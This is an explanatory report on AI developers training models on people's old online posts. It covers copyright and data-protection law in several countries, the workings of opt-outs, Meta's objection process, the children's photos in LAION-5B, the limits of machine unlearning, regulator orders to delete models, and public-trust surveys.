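Japan is more permissive than the EU. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has let anyone use works for data analysis and other purposes that don't involve enjoying what the works express. It doesn't let copyright owners opt out, but it excludes uses that would unreasonably harm their interests. Government guidance from 2024 indicates that the exception doesn't cover training a model to reproduce the creative expression of particular works. Training a general image generator on the holiday photo would normally be allowed, so the woman would have to rely on privacy law.

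Britain permits text and data mining without the owner's consent only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed a wider exception with an opt-out, similar to Article 4. Writers, musicians and publishers objected strongly, and only about 3 percent of respondents to the consultation's online survey supported it. In March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option. A company that copies the photo in Britain to train a commercial model therefore still needs permission.

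Australia has refused to create an exception. The Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, raised the idea in August 2025, but the attorney-general ruled it out that October, and the government repeated its refusal in 2026. The refusal protects copyright owners less than it seems to, because a country's copyright law generally covers only copying that takes place there. A developer who downloads an Australian's photo to a server in California can still argue fair use there.

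India is considering making AI developers pay for the works they train on. In December 2025 a government committee proposed letting developers train on any work they can lawfully access, and owners could not refuse. Developers would pay a share of their revenue to a central body, which would distribute it to creators. The committee also wanted payment from companies that had already trained their models, so the scheme could cover past uses, which an opt-out can't. To receive any money, the woman would have to register her photo with the central body, which few people are likely to do for an old holiday picture.

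## Do opt-outs work for content that is already online?

An opt-out can keep old posts out of future training if the person who posted them hears about it, can still log in and uses it. Few people have opted out in the cases where figures have been published. For websites, the company that supplies the site's software often decides whether to opt out. People who appear in someone else's photos have no simple way to opt out.

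### Objecting to Meta's training

In April 2025 Meta began notifying its EU users in its apps and by email. Each notice linked to an objection form, according to Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025). The DPC (2025) noted that Meta had also notified users in 2024 and had kept the form available for over a year. ITV's *Meta to use Instagram and Facebook posts for AI training* (2024) reported that Meta had promised British users notices in its apps. A notice inside an app reaches only people who still open it. If the woman posted her holiday photo on Facebook and hasn't logged in for years, Meta could have reached her only by email, at an address she still reads.

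Anyone who missed the notice had to look for the form. *KI-Training bei Meta und Co* (2025), a guide from the German consumer centre Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg, describes the steps on Facebook. The user opens the menu, goes to the settings, scrolls to the privacy policy, taps the word "object", enters an email address and sends the form. Verbraucherzentrale Südtirol, a consumer centre in northern Italy, warned that the forms appear only to people who are logged in.

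The objection form was still online in the autumn of 2026. *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (Cole, 2026) describes users in Britain and the EU who objected through Instagram's privacy centre and received an email approving the request. Cole, whose own accounts are American, used software that made her computer appear to be in London, and later in Belgium. She found the option but got an error page limiting the form to "certain regions".

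Cole's article also states that the GDPR requires explicit consent for using personal data, a common mistake in news reports. Meta relies on legitimate interest instead, so it offers a form for objecting and doesn't ask permission first. A reader who believes the article may think her posts will stay out of training if she does nothing, when in fact they will be included.

Meta requires less from people who object than the law allows. *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), a guide from Hamburg's data protection regulator (HmbBfDI), explains that the box for reasons is optional and that an objection takes effect once Meta confirms it. One objection covers all the accounts a user has linked in Meta's Accounts Centre, but each unlinked account needs its own. Someone with a forgotten, unlinked second Instagram profile from 2012 would have to regain access to it to object.

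Both Meta's AI training and objections to it cover old posts. Meta announced that it would use all public information on adults' profiles, however old, and the Hamburg regulator says an objection is effective for all future training. *Missed the meta AI deadline?*, from the German university RPTU, was less clear. It told latecomers to object if they did not want to share "future content", which could leave readers thinking that a late objection does nothing for their old posts. The regulator's account is more convincing because the right to object concerns what a company does with data after the objection, whenever the person posted it.

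A late objection can't undo training that has already happened. Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg warned that only people who objected by 26 May 2025, the day before Meta started, could completely prevent the use of their data. Forbrukerrådet (2025), Norway's consumer council, complained that Meta had in effect imposed a deadline, although the GDPR lets people object at any time. Meta did accept later objections, so someone who joined Instagram in June 2025 could object before posting anything. But if someone with sixteen years of public photos missed the date by a month, all of those photos may already have been used in a training run.

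Making old posts private also keeps them out of later training, but it hides them from everyone else. That would be a serious loss for a photographer who uses Instagram to find clients.

### How many people opt out?

noyb's *Only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025) reports a survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany, which noyb commissioned from the Gallup Institute. Almost 75 percent had heard of Meta's plans, and 7 percent wanted Meta to train AI on their data. noyb was campaigning against the training, which is a reason for some caution about the second figure. The first may be higher than in other countries, because German regulators and consumer groups had publicised the objection form. Hearing about the plan is also a long way from filling in the form, and the survey's headline figures don't show how many people did.

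Even in Germany, about a quarter of users had not heard of the plan, so their silence doesn't show that they agreed to it. Island.is, the Icelandic government's website, misleadingly told users that the processing would be "deemed approved" if they didn't object.

In Britain, the ICO (2024) promised to monitor Meta's simplified objection process. Open Rights Group's *ICO fails UK Meta users* called the process inadequate for more than 50 million Facebook and Instagram users. The dispute would be easier to settle if Meta published the number of objections, but Newton-Rex (2024) points out in *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* that companies rarely release such figures.

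When the music library AudioSparx agreed to let Stability AI train on its catalogue, it allowed its members to opt out, and 10 percent did. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who campaigns for opt-in licensing, contrasts this with a poll of 4,274 songwriters, composers and publishers in Australia and New Zealand, 95 percent of whom thought that developers must ask permission. He concludes that most people don't realise they can opt out, and also cites teachers on the course site Udemy who heard about an opt-out only after it had closed. Lack of awareness probably explains part of the gap, but the two figures come from different groups of people, and some AudioSparx members may have liked the deal.

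Programmers have used opt-outs even less. The Stack is a public collection of source code for training AI, and its makers let programmers remove their work. According to *SantaCoder* (2023), nine requests covering 299 code repositories had arrived by the first cut-off date, in October 2022. The collection already excluded 161 of those repositories because of their licences. For a much larger second version, the developers used X to announce the training and offered a search tool that showed people whether their code was included. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reports that 91 users and organisations had opted out by November 2023. Their requests removed 22,066 of about 654 million files, or roughly one in 30,000.

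Low take-up is weaker evidence here that people didn't know about the opt-out. Much of this code carries licences that already allow almost any reuse, so many of the programmers who wrote it may have been content to leave it in. But the figures don't distinguish them from programmers who never heard about the opt-out, perhaps because they don't follow the developers on X or abandoned their project in 2011.

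The company Spawning built a website where artists could search for their pictures in the training dataset LAION-5B and ask Stability AI to leave them out of its next image generator. By March 2023 it had collected opt-outs for about 80 million artworks. Individuals submitted only about 40,000 of these, and the rest came through platforms such as ArtStation and large rightholders such as Shutterstock, according to Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023). The Decoder reported that some of those platforms had excluded their users' images by default.

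The low individual figure isn't surprising, because artists had to upload each picture, look through the search results and select every match. AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter by AI researchers, put the cost of this work at $25 million, valuing an artist's time at $15 an hour. For anyone with twenty years of pictures online, one platform's decision did far more than an evening of selecting pictures by hand.

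### Who sets a website's opt-out?

Website owners can opt out by putting a signal in robots.txt or elsewhere on the site. A new signal covers old pages as well as new ones, but only when a crawler next visits, and it has no effect on copies elsewhere. Newton-Rex has published music on MySpace, Bebo, SoundCloud and many other sites, and he can't edit robots.txt on any of them. Attaching an opt-out to the file itself doesn't solve the problem either, because sites such as X strip metadata from uploaded pictures.

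Many owners can't use robots.txt even on their own sites. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Savage and co-authors, 2024) surveyed 203 professional artists. According to a summary by UC San Diego, 96 percent wanted a tool to deter AI crawlers, but more than 60 percent were unfamiliar with robots.txt. The researchers also examined eight website builders and hosts. Four gave customers no way to change robots.txt, as longform.social reports, and only one, Carbonmade, blocked AI crawlers by default.

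Lawenda has measured how often the company behind a site decides whether it opts out of AI training. In October 2026, his crawler tried to visit every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain that Common Crawl had recorded, and it reached 3,445,751 sites. From each it collected robots.txt, the home page's hidden tags and a few other files in which owners can refuse AI training. He counted a site as opting out if, for example, it barred a named AI crawler from all its pages or carried the line "ai-train=no".

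Lawenda compared the files with the standard templates of e-commerce platforms, hosting companies and other vendors to find out who wrote each signal. He separated opt-outs that a vendor switches on by default from those that the site owner has to switch on. He also picked out files that were identical on several sites, which suggests their owners copied them or used the same software. The remaining files each appeared on only one site.

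Of the sites, 45,837, or 1.3 percent, opted out. The share ranged from 0.70 percent in Germany to 3.82 percent in the Czech Republic. Vendor defaults accounted for 78 percent of Czech opt-outs and 71 percent of Slovak ones, but only 15 to 20 percent in the other three countries. Most of the Czech and Slovak defaults came from one e-commerce platform, Shoptet. Lawenda calculates that without Shoptet, the Czech rate would drop to 0.84 percent, close to Germany's.

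Lawenda uses the term "delegated consent" for a consent signal that a platform or host sets on behalf of its users. These signals can change quickly. In archived copies of 25 Shoptet shops, the opt-out line appeared on 23 between August and September 2026, probably through one software update. The change could have applied an AI training opt-out to ten years of a shop's product descriptions and customer reviews without the owner doing anything.

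The default has a very large effect. The table gives the share of each vendor's sites that carried the opt-out, and how many sites that would be out of 100,000.

| Vendor | Setting | Share with the opt-out | Per 100,000 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| IdoSell (Polish online shops) | On unless the owner changes it | 95.2% | 95,200 |
| Shoptet (Czech online shops) | On unless the owner changes it | 60.3% | 60,300 |
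| Cloudflare (delivers and protects websites) | Off unless the owner switches it on | 0.32% to 2.09% | 320 to 2,090 |
| Squarespace (website builder) | Off unless the owner switches it on | 0.19% | 190 |

Moving 100,000 sites from the second kind of setting to the first would therefore add at least 58,000 opt-outs, if the two groups of owners respond to the same setting in the same way. They may not, since a Czech shopkeeper and a Squarespace blogger have different reasons to care. But a difference this large is hard to explain by the owners' opinions alone.

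Neither figure shows how many owners made an informed choice. Of the 60,300 shopkeepers, an unknown number have never seen the setting, and some might prefer AI companies to use their product pages. Among the 97,910 or more Cloudflare customers without the signal, some would refuse if asked, and others are happy to be included. About 1 percent of the Shoptet shops carried a line permitting all uses. Adding that line probably does reflect a decision, and it is about as rare as switching on an opt-out. Most owners appear neither to opt out nor to grant permission. Even among the artists in Liu and Savage's study, who had strong views, only 17 percent used Squarespace's AI setting, according to longform.social.

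Lists of sites from Common Crawl undercount opt-outs, because a site that blocks Common Crawl's crawler rarely gets onto them. Lawenda measured this gap in Slovakia, the only one of the five countries whose registry publishes every domain. He drew 10,000 Slovak domains at random and could reach 7,787 of them. Of the sites on the Common Crawl list, 2.94 percent opted out, compared with 4.78 percent of those missing from it and 4.30 percent of the whole sample. The list therefore understated the opt-out rate by about a third.

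Vendor defaults produced 30 percent of the opt-outs in the sample, compared with 71 percent on the Slovak list. The share on the list was higher because the list was missing owners who block Common Crawl themselves, so the range of 15 to 78 percent for vendor defaults in the five countries is probably too high. But Lawenda's figures for files that appear on only one site overstate how many owners wrote their own files, because software generated many of those too.

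The study also covers only one month in five countries, and its Polish list came from more sources than the others. A host can block crawlers in its network without leaving a trace in any file, and Lawenda didn't test whether crawlers obeyed the signals. He also didn't ask owners whether they knew about their settings, so these counts aren't evidence about consent. The law is unsettled on whether a vendor's default counts as the owner's own reservation.

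Lawenda's data weaken one of Newton-Rex's objections. In 2024 he argued that opting out of AI training meant disappearing from search engines that use AI. Shoptet's default line allows search and refuses only training, and 93 percent of Czech opt-outs in 2026 also refused only training. Small shops can now refuse training and still allow search, provided that search companies respect the distinction.

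A study by Surfshark, which sells privacy software, found in May 2026 that eight of the ten most popular social networks had AI training switched on by default, according to PPC Land. Whether a default allows training or prevents it, it relies on people not changing their settings.

### People who cannot opt out

Meta's ordinary objection form is behind a login, so relatives who want to object for someone who has died need that person's account details. The requirement also excludes people who have lost both their password and the email address linked to their account. They may still be able to ask for help recovering the account, but many won't know they have a reason to.

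Meta acknowledges that its training can include personal data of people who don't use its services, such as the friend on the beach, when somebody posts a photo of them. The Hamburg regulator explains that an objection doesn't cover photos on other people's accounts, so opening a Facebook account and objecting from there wouldn't help him. The regulator suggests asking the account holder to object or to delete the picture. That works only if he knows about the photo and can still find the woman who posted it, and if she can still log in.

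Meta has a separate form for people without accounts who want to object to training on data from other sources, such as the open web. It requires more detail than the ordinary form, as well as supporting documents. A person who doesn't know which pictures of him exist would find it hard to provide either.

Children depend on adults to opt out for them. Meta's exemption for under-18s applies only to accounts whose holders are registered as minors, as Datenschutz Sachsen-Anhalt's *Meta Platforms will Daten seiner europäischen Kunden zum Training von KI-Diensten nutzen* (2025) explains. It doesn't cover a teenager who gave a false date of birth or, as Meta's privacy director conceded for Australia, a toddler pictured on her father's public profile. Developers may have trained many models on the toddler's pictures before she is old enough to object.

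### Children's photos in LAION-5B

The campaign group Human Rights Watch (2024) searched part of the LAION-5B dataset and found 170 photos of Brazilian children from at least ten states. One showed a two-year-old touching the fingers of her newborn sister. The caption and information embedded in the file gave both girls' names and the exact location of the hospital where the baby had been born nine years earlier. Some of the photos had been online for a decade before LAION built the dataset.

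In July, Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) added 190 photos of Australian children. Families had posted some of them on blogs and photo-sharing sites, but schools and hired photographers had uploaded others, so the parents may not have controlled those pages. One image came from a YouTube video that its creator had set to "unlisted". That setting keeps a video out of search results, which made it a sensible precaution against curious strangers, but it did not stop a scraper.

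Human Rights Watch reviewed less than 0.0001 percent of the dataset's 5.85 billion entries, or fewer than 5,850. It considers its count a large underestimate, which is surely right, but nobcan work out a total from it without knowing how the group chose which entries to review. It also warned of a particular harm to Indigenous Australians, many of whom restrict the reproduction of photos of dead people during mourning, a practice that no objection form takes into account.

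LAION confirmed on 1 June 2024 that the children's photos were in the dataset and promised to remove them. It also said that children and their guardians were responsible for taking the pictures off the internet, which it considered the best protection. Deleting the original photo does prevent later downloads through LAION-5B, because the dataset holds only web addresses. But a parent can't delete a picture from a preschool's website, and nobody had told these families that their photos were in a dataset.

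Human Rights Watch (2024) told a UN committee that LAION had still not confirmed the removal by 16 August. Two weeks later, LAION released a cleaned version of the dataset, Re-LAION-5B. It had withdrawn the original in December 2023, after a Stanford researcher found links to suspected child abuse images in it. According to LAION (2024), Human Rights Watch reported 399 links and only some led to private information, but LAION removed every match as a precaution.

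Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024) confirmed that the photos were gone from the new version. It counted 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children, numbers that aren't directly comparable with LAION's count of links. LAION urged everyone who still had the old dataset to switch to the new one or delete the same entries, but it couldn't make them do so, and models already trained on the photos were unaffected.

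Pictures can be removed from a dataset even when they are ten years old. It happened here because a professional organisation, Human Rights Watch, searched the data, identified the children and pressed LAION for three months. It could do this only because LAION had made its dataset public. Most companies keep theirs secret, so a family has no way of checking them.

### The case for opt-outs

Defenders of opt-outs argue that asking everyone for permission is impractical. A developer who scrapes billions of pages has no contact details for most of the people who wrote them, and an opt-in rule would exclude everything by authors who have died or left the sites where they posted. It could exclude a retired engineer's explanations on an old forum, even though he might have been glad to have them used. The loss would matter more in languages with less text online. Lawenda points out that even the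 default settings of a few platforms affect how much Czech, Slovak and Hungarian material remains for training.

They also argue that opt-in would skew the data. People who opt in probably don't write like everyone else. Lawenda cites research showing that people who consent to share their online data with researchers differ from those who don't. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), Meta had considered artificial data as an alternative, and the Cologne court accepted that it wouldn't work as well.

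Opt-outs also skew the data. In Lawenda's study, sites on a list of popular websites opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as other sites, so professionally run pages disappear from the data first. The distortion is smaller when only a few percent opt out. But so few opt out partly because many people don't know they can, and a developer can hardly count that lack of awareness as an advantage of the system.

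The practical argument for opt-outs is much stronger for scrapers than for social networks. Meta sent notices to its European users in two successive years, so it could have included a yes-or-no question. Cloudflare already asks the owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers, which shows that a company can ask for a decision without setting a default. Some users would click whatever dismissed the question, as they do with cookie banners, but the answers would still be better evidence of what people want than an untouched setting.

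For accounts whose owners can't answer, a network could use login records, which it normally has, to leave out posts from any account that nobody has opened since it announced the training. It would lose part of its archive as training data, including some posts by people who wouldn't have minded. This would protect the woman if she had lost her password or died, but it would protect her friend only if she had stopped using the account. To protect him if she still used it, the network would also have to blur faces and remove names from captions.

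## Can a post be removed once a model has learned from it?

Suppose the woman wants the holiday photo gone in December 2026. By then it may exist in four places: the live post on the network, copies in web archives and training datasets, a model that a developer trained on those copies, and other models built from that one. She can delete the live post in a minute, but each later place is harder to clear. Nobody has a reliable way to remove a single photo or caption from a model without retraining it.

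### The live post and its copies

Once she deletes the post, later crawls can't pick it up. Her friend can't delete it himself, but if he lives in the EU, he can ask the network to erase it under Article 17 of the GDPR, which gives people a right to erasure on certain grounds. The network may also have copied the photo into a training dataset, but that copy is technically easy to remove because each item has its own entry.

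Deleting a post stops later downloads of its picture through tables of image addresses such as LAION-5B. But the caption stays in the table, and developers who downloaded the picture earlier still have their copies.

The caption may also remain in Common Crawl's archive. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Skrenta (2025), who directs Common Crawl, explained that it can't edit its archive files without breaking their integrity. When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl leaves the addresses out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools. Skrenta was responding to an article in *The Atlantic* that accused Common Crawl of lying to publishers, which he denied. He added that a search result of "no captures" doesn't show what the files contain, so the woman could search for her page, find nothing and wrongly conclude that it was gone. MediaPost reported that the News/Media Alliance,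 an American publishers' association, still complains that Common Crawl is "failing to honor our opt outs to remove content already taken".

### Why a model has no entry to delete

Training on the photo changed many of the model's weights by tiny amounts, and the other items in the dataset changed the same weights. No weight holds only the photo's effect, so the developer can't look it up and erase it. Subtracting the photo's changes doesn't work either, because every later adjustment depended on the weights at that moment and would have been slightly different without the photo.

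The influence of one old caption may be too small to detect. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted texts into the training data of language models a known number of times. They then ran four standard tests for whether a model has trained on a given text. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the tests scored between 0.53 and 0.55 for book passages that appeared once in their largest model's training data, and between 0.95 and 1 for passages that appeared 256 times.

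This is mostly good for the woman's privacy, but it also means she could hardly prove from the model alone that the developer had used her caption, or check afterwards that the developer had removed it.

### Retraining, filters and unlearning

Retraining from scratch gives the strongest guarantee of removal. The developer deletes the post from the dataset and trains a new model on the rest, so the new model learns nothing from the deleted post. The guarantee covers only the copies the developer finds, so a repost on another site could stay in the dataset. According to *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), one training run for a large model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. No developer will pay that for each request, but a developer could collect requests and apply them all when it trains its next model, with the old model staying in use until then.

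An output filter costs far less. It is a separate program that checks a model's answers and blocks, for example, any that give the friend's name together with the town. The filter doesn't change the weights, so anyone with a copy of them can run the model without it. Instructions not to discuss someone have the same weakness. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) describes such methods as attempts to suppress knowledge while someone is using the model.

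Machine unlearning covers methods that try to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, define the goal as a model that behaves as if it had never trained on the data. Approximate methods try to get there by changing the existing weights. The developer assembles a "forget set" of items to remove and a "retain set", a sample of the data whose effects the model should keep. In a common version, software adjusts the weights to maximise this sum:

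(average prediction error on the forget set) + λ × (average score for unchanged behaviour on the retain set)

The number λ sets how much the second part counts. Ordinary training reduces prediction error, so the first part amounts to running training backwards on the unwanted items. This takes much less computing than a new training run, but it doesn't guarantee that the items' influence is gone.

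In two recent evaluations, approximate methods fell well short of the goal. Wei and colleagues tested three of them on a model with 8 billion weights, trained on 500 billion tokens. They had inserted invented biographies and passages from little-read books into the training data, repeating some of these texts 256 times. They then tried to remove half of the repeated texts from the model and keep the other half. For comparison, they had a twin model trained without any of the inserted texts. A successful method would make the first model match the twin on the removed texts and leave it unchanged on everything else.

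None of the three methods achieved this. They all weakened the model's memory of the targeted texts, but they also damaged its memory of the texts it was supposed to keep and its performance on similar texts it had never seen. If the same happened with holiday captions, removing the woman's caption would also remove some of what the model had learned from other people's captions.

Hu and colleagues tested whether unlearning erases information or only hides it. They invented 400 people, each with a birth year, blood type, postcode and social insurance number, and trained a model to memorise 6,400 questions and answers about them. They then applied five unlearning methods to some of the answers. After one method, the model usually produced nonsense when asked for a postcode, but the researchers recovered up to 97 percent of those postcodes by examining the probabilities inside the model. The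 method had made the correct answers so unlikely that ordinary users wouldn't see them, but anyone with full access to the model could still detect them.

The 97 percent is a worst case that requires access customers of a commercial chatbot don't have. Both experiments also used texts the models had memorised thoroughly, which are probably harder to remove than an ordinary caption.

Even a removal method that works can leave visible signs. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) found that most methods leave a model producing gibberish when asked about the removed topic. One model, asked who had advised Steve Jobs on his cancer treatment, repeated the word "novalis" over and over. A reply like that could suggest to a user that somebody had wanted something removed.

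### Models built from other models

Many developers publish their models' weights, and other companies fine-tune the models, training them a little further for a particular job. Each fine-tuned version starts with whatever the original learned from the photo. If the developer later makes the original model unlearn the photo, the fine-tuned versions don't change.

*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that tests on a model can't yet establish that content is gone from the systems around the model, or that it is still gone after later updates. A chatbot may look things up in a document collection or keep a memory of past conversations. Someone can delete entries from either, but making the model unlearn a post doesn't delete them.

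The developers of Apertus, an open language model from Swiss public research institutions, leave part of the task of removing personal data to its users. The model's use policy, quoted in *Apertus*, a thread on an open-source software forum, makes each user an "independent controller", the GDPR's term for someone responsible for a use of personal data. The developers promise users an output filter file based on the deletion requests they receive, and advise downloading it every six months. In July 2026, about ten months after the model's release, Swiss AI's model page, *Apertus-70B-2509*, still read "Currently no output filter is provided".

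European law may require a developer to do more. The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) covers cases where one company trains a model unlawfully and another uses it. Under the opinion, a developer that erases data may have to notify the second company. The second company should also check where the training data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a violation. This could work between businesses with contracts, but a developer whose model anyone can download doesn't know whom to notify.

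### Applying today's opt-outs to old crawls

A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by removing unwanted material before training. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes doing this by applying website owners' recent opt-outs to old crawls, which opt-outs normally don't affect.

They ranked websites by how much text each contributed to two large collections based on Common Crawl, then selected the top million English sites and the top million in other languages. For every site they could still reach, they fetched the January 2025 robots.txt file and checked whether it blocked AI crawlers. They then removed whatever it blocked from all their crawls between 2013 and 2024. They estimate that this removed about 8 percent of the English tokens and 4 percent of those in other languages.

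The team also replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with neutral markers. To limit memorisation, they left out about one token in 50 when calculating the model's prediction errors. The model never learned to predict those tokens, which makes long passages harder to recite. They report that this prevented word-for-word recall even of passages that appeared 128 times in training.

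The filter works least well for some of the oldest content. If a site had no robots.txt file available in January 2025, the team kept its pages. A forum that closed in 2015 had no way to opt out, so its members' posts could stay in the dataset while posts from a surviving forum that opted out were removed. Like any robots.txt rule, the filter also doesn't help a person who objects when the site's owner doesn't.

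The list of refusals also goes out of date. Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, was trained on data up to April 2026. According to the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), the developers used the same list from January 2025, so they would not have removed older pages from a site that first refused in the summer of 2025. The new version was also trained on images. The summary lists two image collections that went through the robots.txt filter, but does not include a selection of 12 million LAION images among them.

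Even so, this method avoids the main weakness of unlearning. A model can't retain anything from a page that its developers removed before training, unless a copy remained elsewhere in the data. Fetching the files again before each new model would take few resources compared with the training, which for Apertus used up to 4,096 specialised processors.

### Orders to delete a model

Regulators can also target the model itself. Everalbum, a Californian company, ran a photo storage app called Ever. In January 2021 the FTC alleged that the company had switched on face recognition for most users without asking, and had promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts but kept them. According to the lawyers Millar and Marshall, the FTC also alleged that Everalbum had combined users' photos with millions from public sources to develop face recognition that it sold to businesses.

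Under its settlement, Everalbum had to delete the photos of people who had left, along with the models and algorithms it had developed from users' pictures. A legal commentary on JD Supra called this an "exceptional step". Deleting only the photos would have let the company keep most of what it had gained from them.

In a more recent case, the FTC settled with the dating site OkCupid and its parent company in March 2026, without a fine. OkCupid had given about three million user photos to Clarifai, a face recognition company, in 2014, without telling the users and in breach of its own privacy policy. Riverfront Times' *Your 2014 OkCupid Profile Might Be Powering Facial Recognition Tech* pointed out that the settlement did not require Clarifai to delete anything. But on 7 April Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photos, and it told a member of Congress that it had also deleted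 the models trained on them, according to PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026).

Scatter Lab, which South Korea's regulator later fined over its chatbot Iruda, decided in January 2021 to discard the chatbot's database and language model. Koo reports in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* that the company still saw no risk of a leak from the model, because it stored what it had learned as numbers. That is a weak defence, since models that can recite their training data also store what they learned as numbers. Scatter Lab kept the original chats. It promised not to use them in future models, but would delete them only for users who asked.

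In Europe, the EDPB's opinion covers regulators' powers over unlawfully trained models. A regulator may fine the company, temporarily restrict the processing or order the company to erase part of the dataset. If partial erasure isn't possible, the regulator may order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model or both. Any such order must be proportionate. Regulators may consider the risks to people, the seriousness of the violation, the volume of personal data, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. They may also consider that the company could retrain the model instead.

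Under the opinion, a developer can keep an unlawfully trained model if the model is anonymous, because the GDPR then doesn't apply to its later use and the unlawful training should not affect that use. A model is anonymous only if the chance of getting anyone's personal data out of it is insignificant, taking into account all the means that people are reasonably likely to use, and a developer can't merely assert that this is so. The recovery of "forgotten" postcodes suggests that unlearning alone would often not be enough to make a model anonymous, at least if its weights are public.

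### Could a regulator order a large general model deleted?

Everalbum, Clarifai and Scatter Lab built their models for narrow purposes. A large general model may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and many people and businesses may depend on it. Deleting such a model over one holiday photo would be plainly disproportionate. The photo poses little risk to the two people in it, and the developer could protect them almost as well by erasing it from the dataset and leaving it out of the next model. If the weights were public, an order to delete the model would also leave other people's copies in place.

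The case for deletion is much stronger when a company has unlawfully trained on an entire archive of old posts, because the volume of data and the number of people affected would count against the company. If high costs always ruled out deletion, the developers who took the most data would be the safest from deletion, and only small companies like Everalbum would lose their models. A fine doesn't fully solve this, because a rich company can treat the fine as the price of the data.

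Developers can argue that the law was unclear when they trained. Meta, for example, started training in Europe after the Irish regulator had let it proceed and a German court had refused to stop it. It would be harsh to destroy the model because a later court disagreed. But the Irish regulator had not declared the plan lawful, and Meta chose to go ahead before anyone had settled the question.

A regulator could take a middle course between fining the company and ordering it to delete the model immediately. It could order the company to erase the posts from its datasets now, filter the model's outputs, and withdraw the model by a fixed date. Because companies regularly replace their large models, much of the cost would be for training they had already planned. The regulator could also check whether the company had complied by searching its datasets for the posts, whereas no current test can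 reliably show that a model no longer retains what it learned from them.

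## What does it cost developers in public trust?

A developer can act legally and still anger the public. Legitimacy here means public acceptance that a developer is entitled to do what it does. Judges and regulators decide whether training on a holiday photo is legal, but they can't make the woman who posted it accept the practice. People can also accept something that breaks the law. For example, reposting a newspaper cartoon may infringe copyright, but few people think worse of a friend who does it.

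AI training can be legal and still lack public support, as Meta's case in Germany showed in 2025. On 23 May the Cologne court refused to stop Meta from training on public posts, as Taylor Wessing reported. Eleven weeks later noyb (2025) published a survey of German Meta users in which only 7 percent wanted the training. Meta had already answered noyb's warning letter by calling itself "fully compliant with EU data protection rules", according to Brussels Signal's *Meta takes on European digital rights watchdog over user data for AI training* (2025). That answered the legal accusation, but a user could accept it and still object to Meta using her old photos.

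noyb wanted the survey to count in the legal argument too, as evidence of what users could reasonably expect. But people often expect things they don't want, such as a rent increase. Most of those surveyed had heard of Meta's plan, which gave them reason to expect training on whatever they posted afterwards. The survey is therefore better evidence about legitimacy than about the law, and it can't show what anyone expected in 2009.

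### What the surveys asked

Opposition was just as one-sided in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, a survey that Tyler Loakman and Chenghua Lin published in November 2026. They asked whether AI companies "should be able to train models on publicly available data" without "explicit informed consent", giving social media posts, PDFs and YouTube videos as examples. Of 212 members of the public, 90 percent were against and 4 percent in favour. Of 76 practitioners (academics and industry professionals who work on AI), 64 percent were against and 31 percent in favour. The practitioners' opposition is perhaps more surprising, because a consent rule would make their own work harder.

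Neither group is a representative sample. Loakman and Lin recruited people in 2025 through university mailing lists, industry contacts, social media and SurveySwap, a site where people answer one another's questionnaires, and encouraged participants to pass the survey on. More than half of the respondents were born between 1981 and 1996, and most lived in Europe. People with strong feelings about AI are more likely to respond to such a survey. Only 10 percent of the public group expected AI to benefit society in the long term, compared with 17 percent in a much larger American survey by the Pew Research Center. Some of that gap may reflect the different countries, but it suggests that Loakman and Lin's public group was more pessimistic than Pew's respondents.

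The question also mentioned only explicit consent, so someone who would be content with a well-advertised opt-out had no way to say so. noyb's 7 percent figure doesn't show how many of the other users objected, because a user who doesn't care either way also doesn't "want" her data used. Still, both surveys found so few supporters that a better sample would have to give very different results to show a majority for training without consent.

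Neither survey separated old posts from new ones, and no independent survey or experiment appears to have done so by December 2026. The claim that people mind more about old posts is supported only by argument. In its 2025 letter to Meta, for example, Forbrukerrådet argued that people who had shared their data earlier could not reasonably have expected AI training. *From Clicks to Consensus* makes the distinction in an invented example, in which a citizens' panel refuses to allow training on old pictures. Companies could then ask a new panel about pictures that people uploaded once they knew of generative AI, and its members might discuss which websites and kinds of picture to allow. This is a plausible guess about how people would reason, but nobody has tested it.

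Researchers could fairly easily test whether the age of the content affects trust. They could describe the same company and notice to everyone, tell half that the photos date from 2009 and the other half that they date from last month, and compare the answers.

### Notice, settings or the use itself

Unprompted complaints give a fuller idea of what bothers people. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts, made from January 2025 to June 2026 in 1,000 forums where people often discussed harm from AI. The model flagged 575,000 posts as describing such harm or fear of it, and assigned 8,091 of these, or 1.4 percent, to a category for training on people's data without consent.

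More than twice as many posts complained that chatbots had lost track of a conversation, so training on old posts is evidently not what most Reddit users talk about when AI annoys them. But people notice when a chatbot forgets what they said, while hardly anyone can see that a model has trained on their photo. The counts are also rough, since 15 of the 50 model-flagged posts that Rowe and colleagues checked did not describe harm from AI. Most of the team worked at Google, which trains its own models, though the complaints they published are unflattering to the industry.

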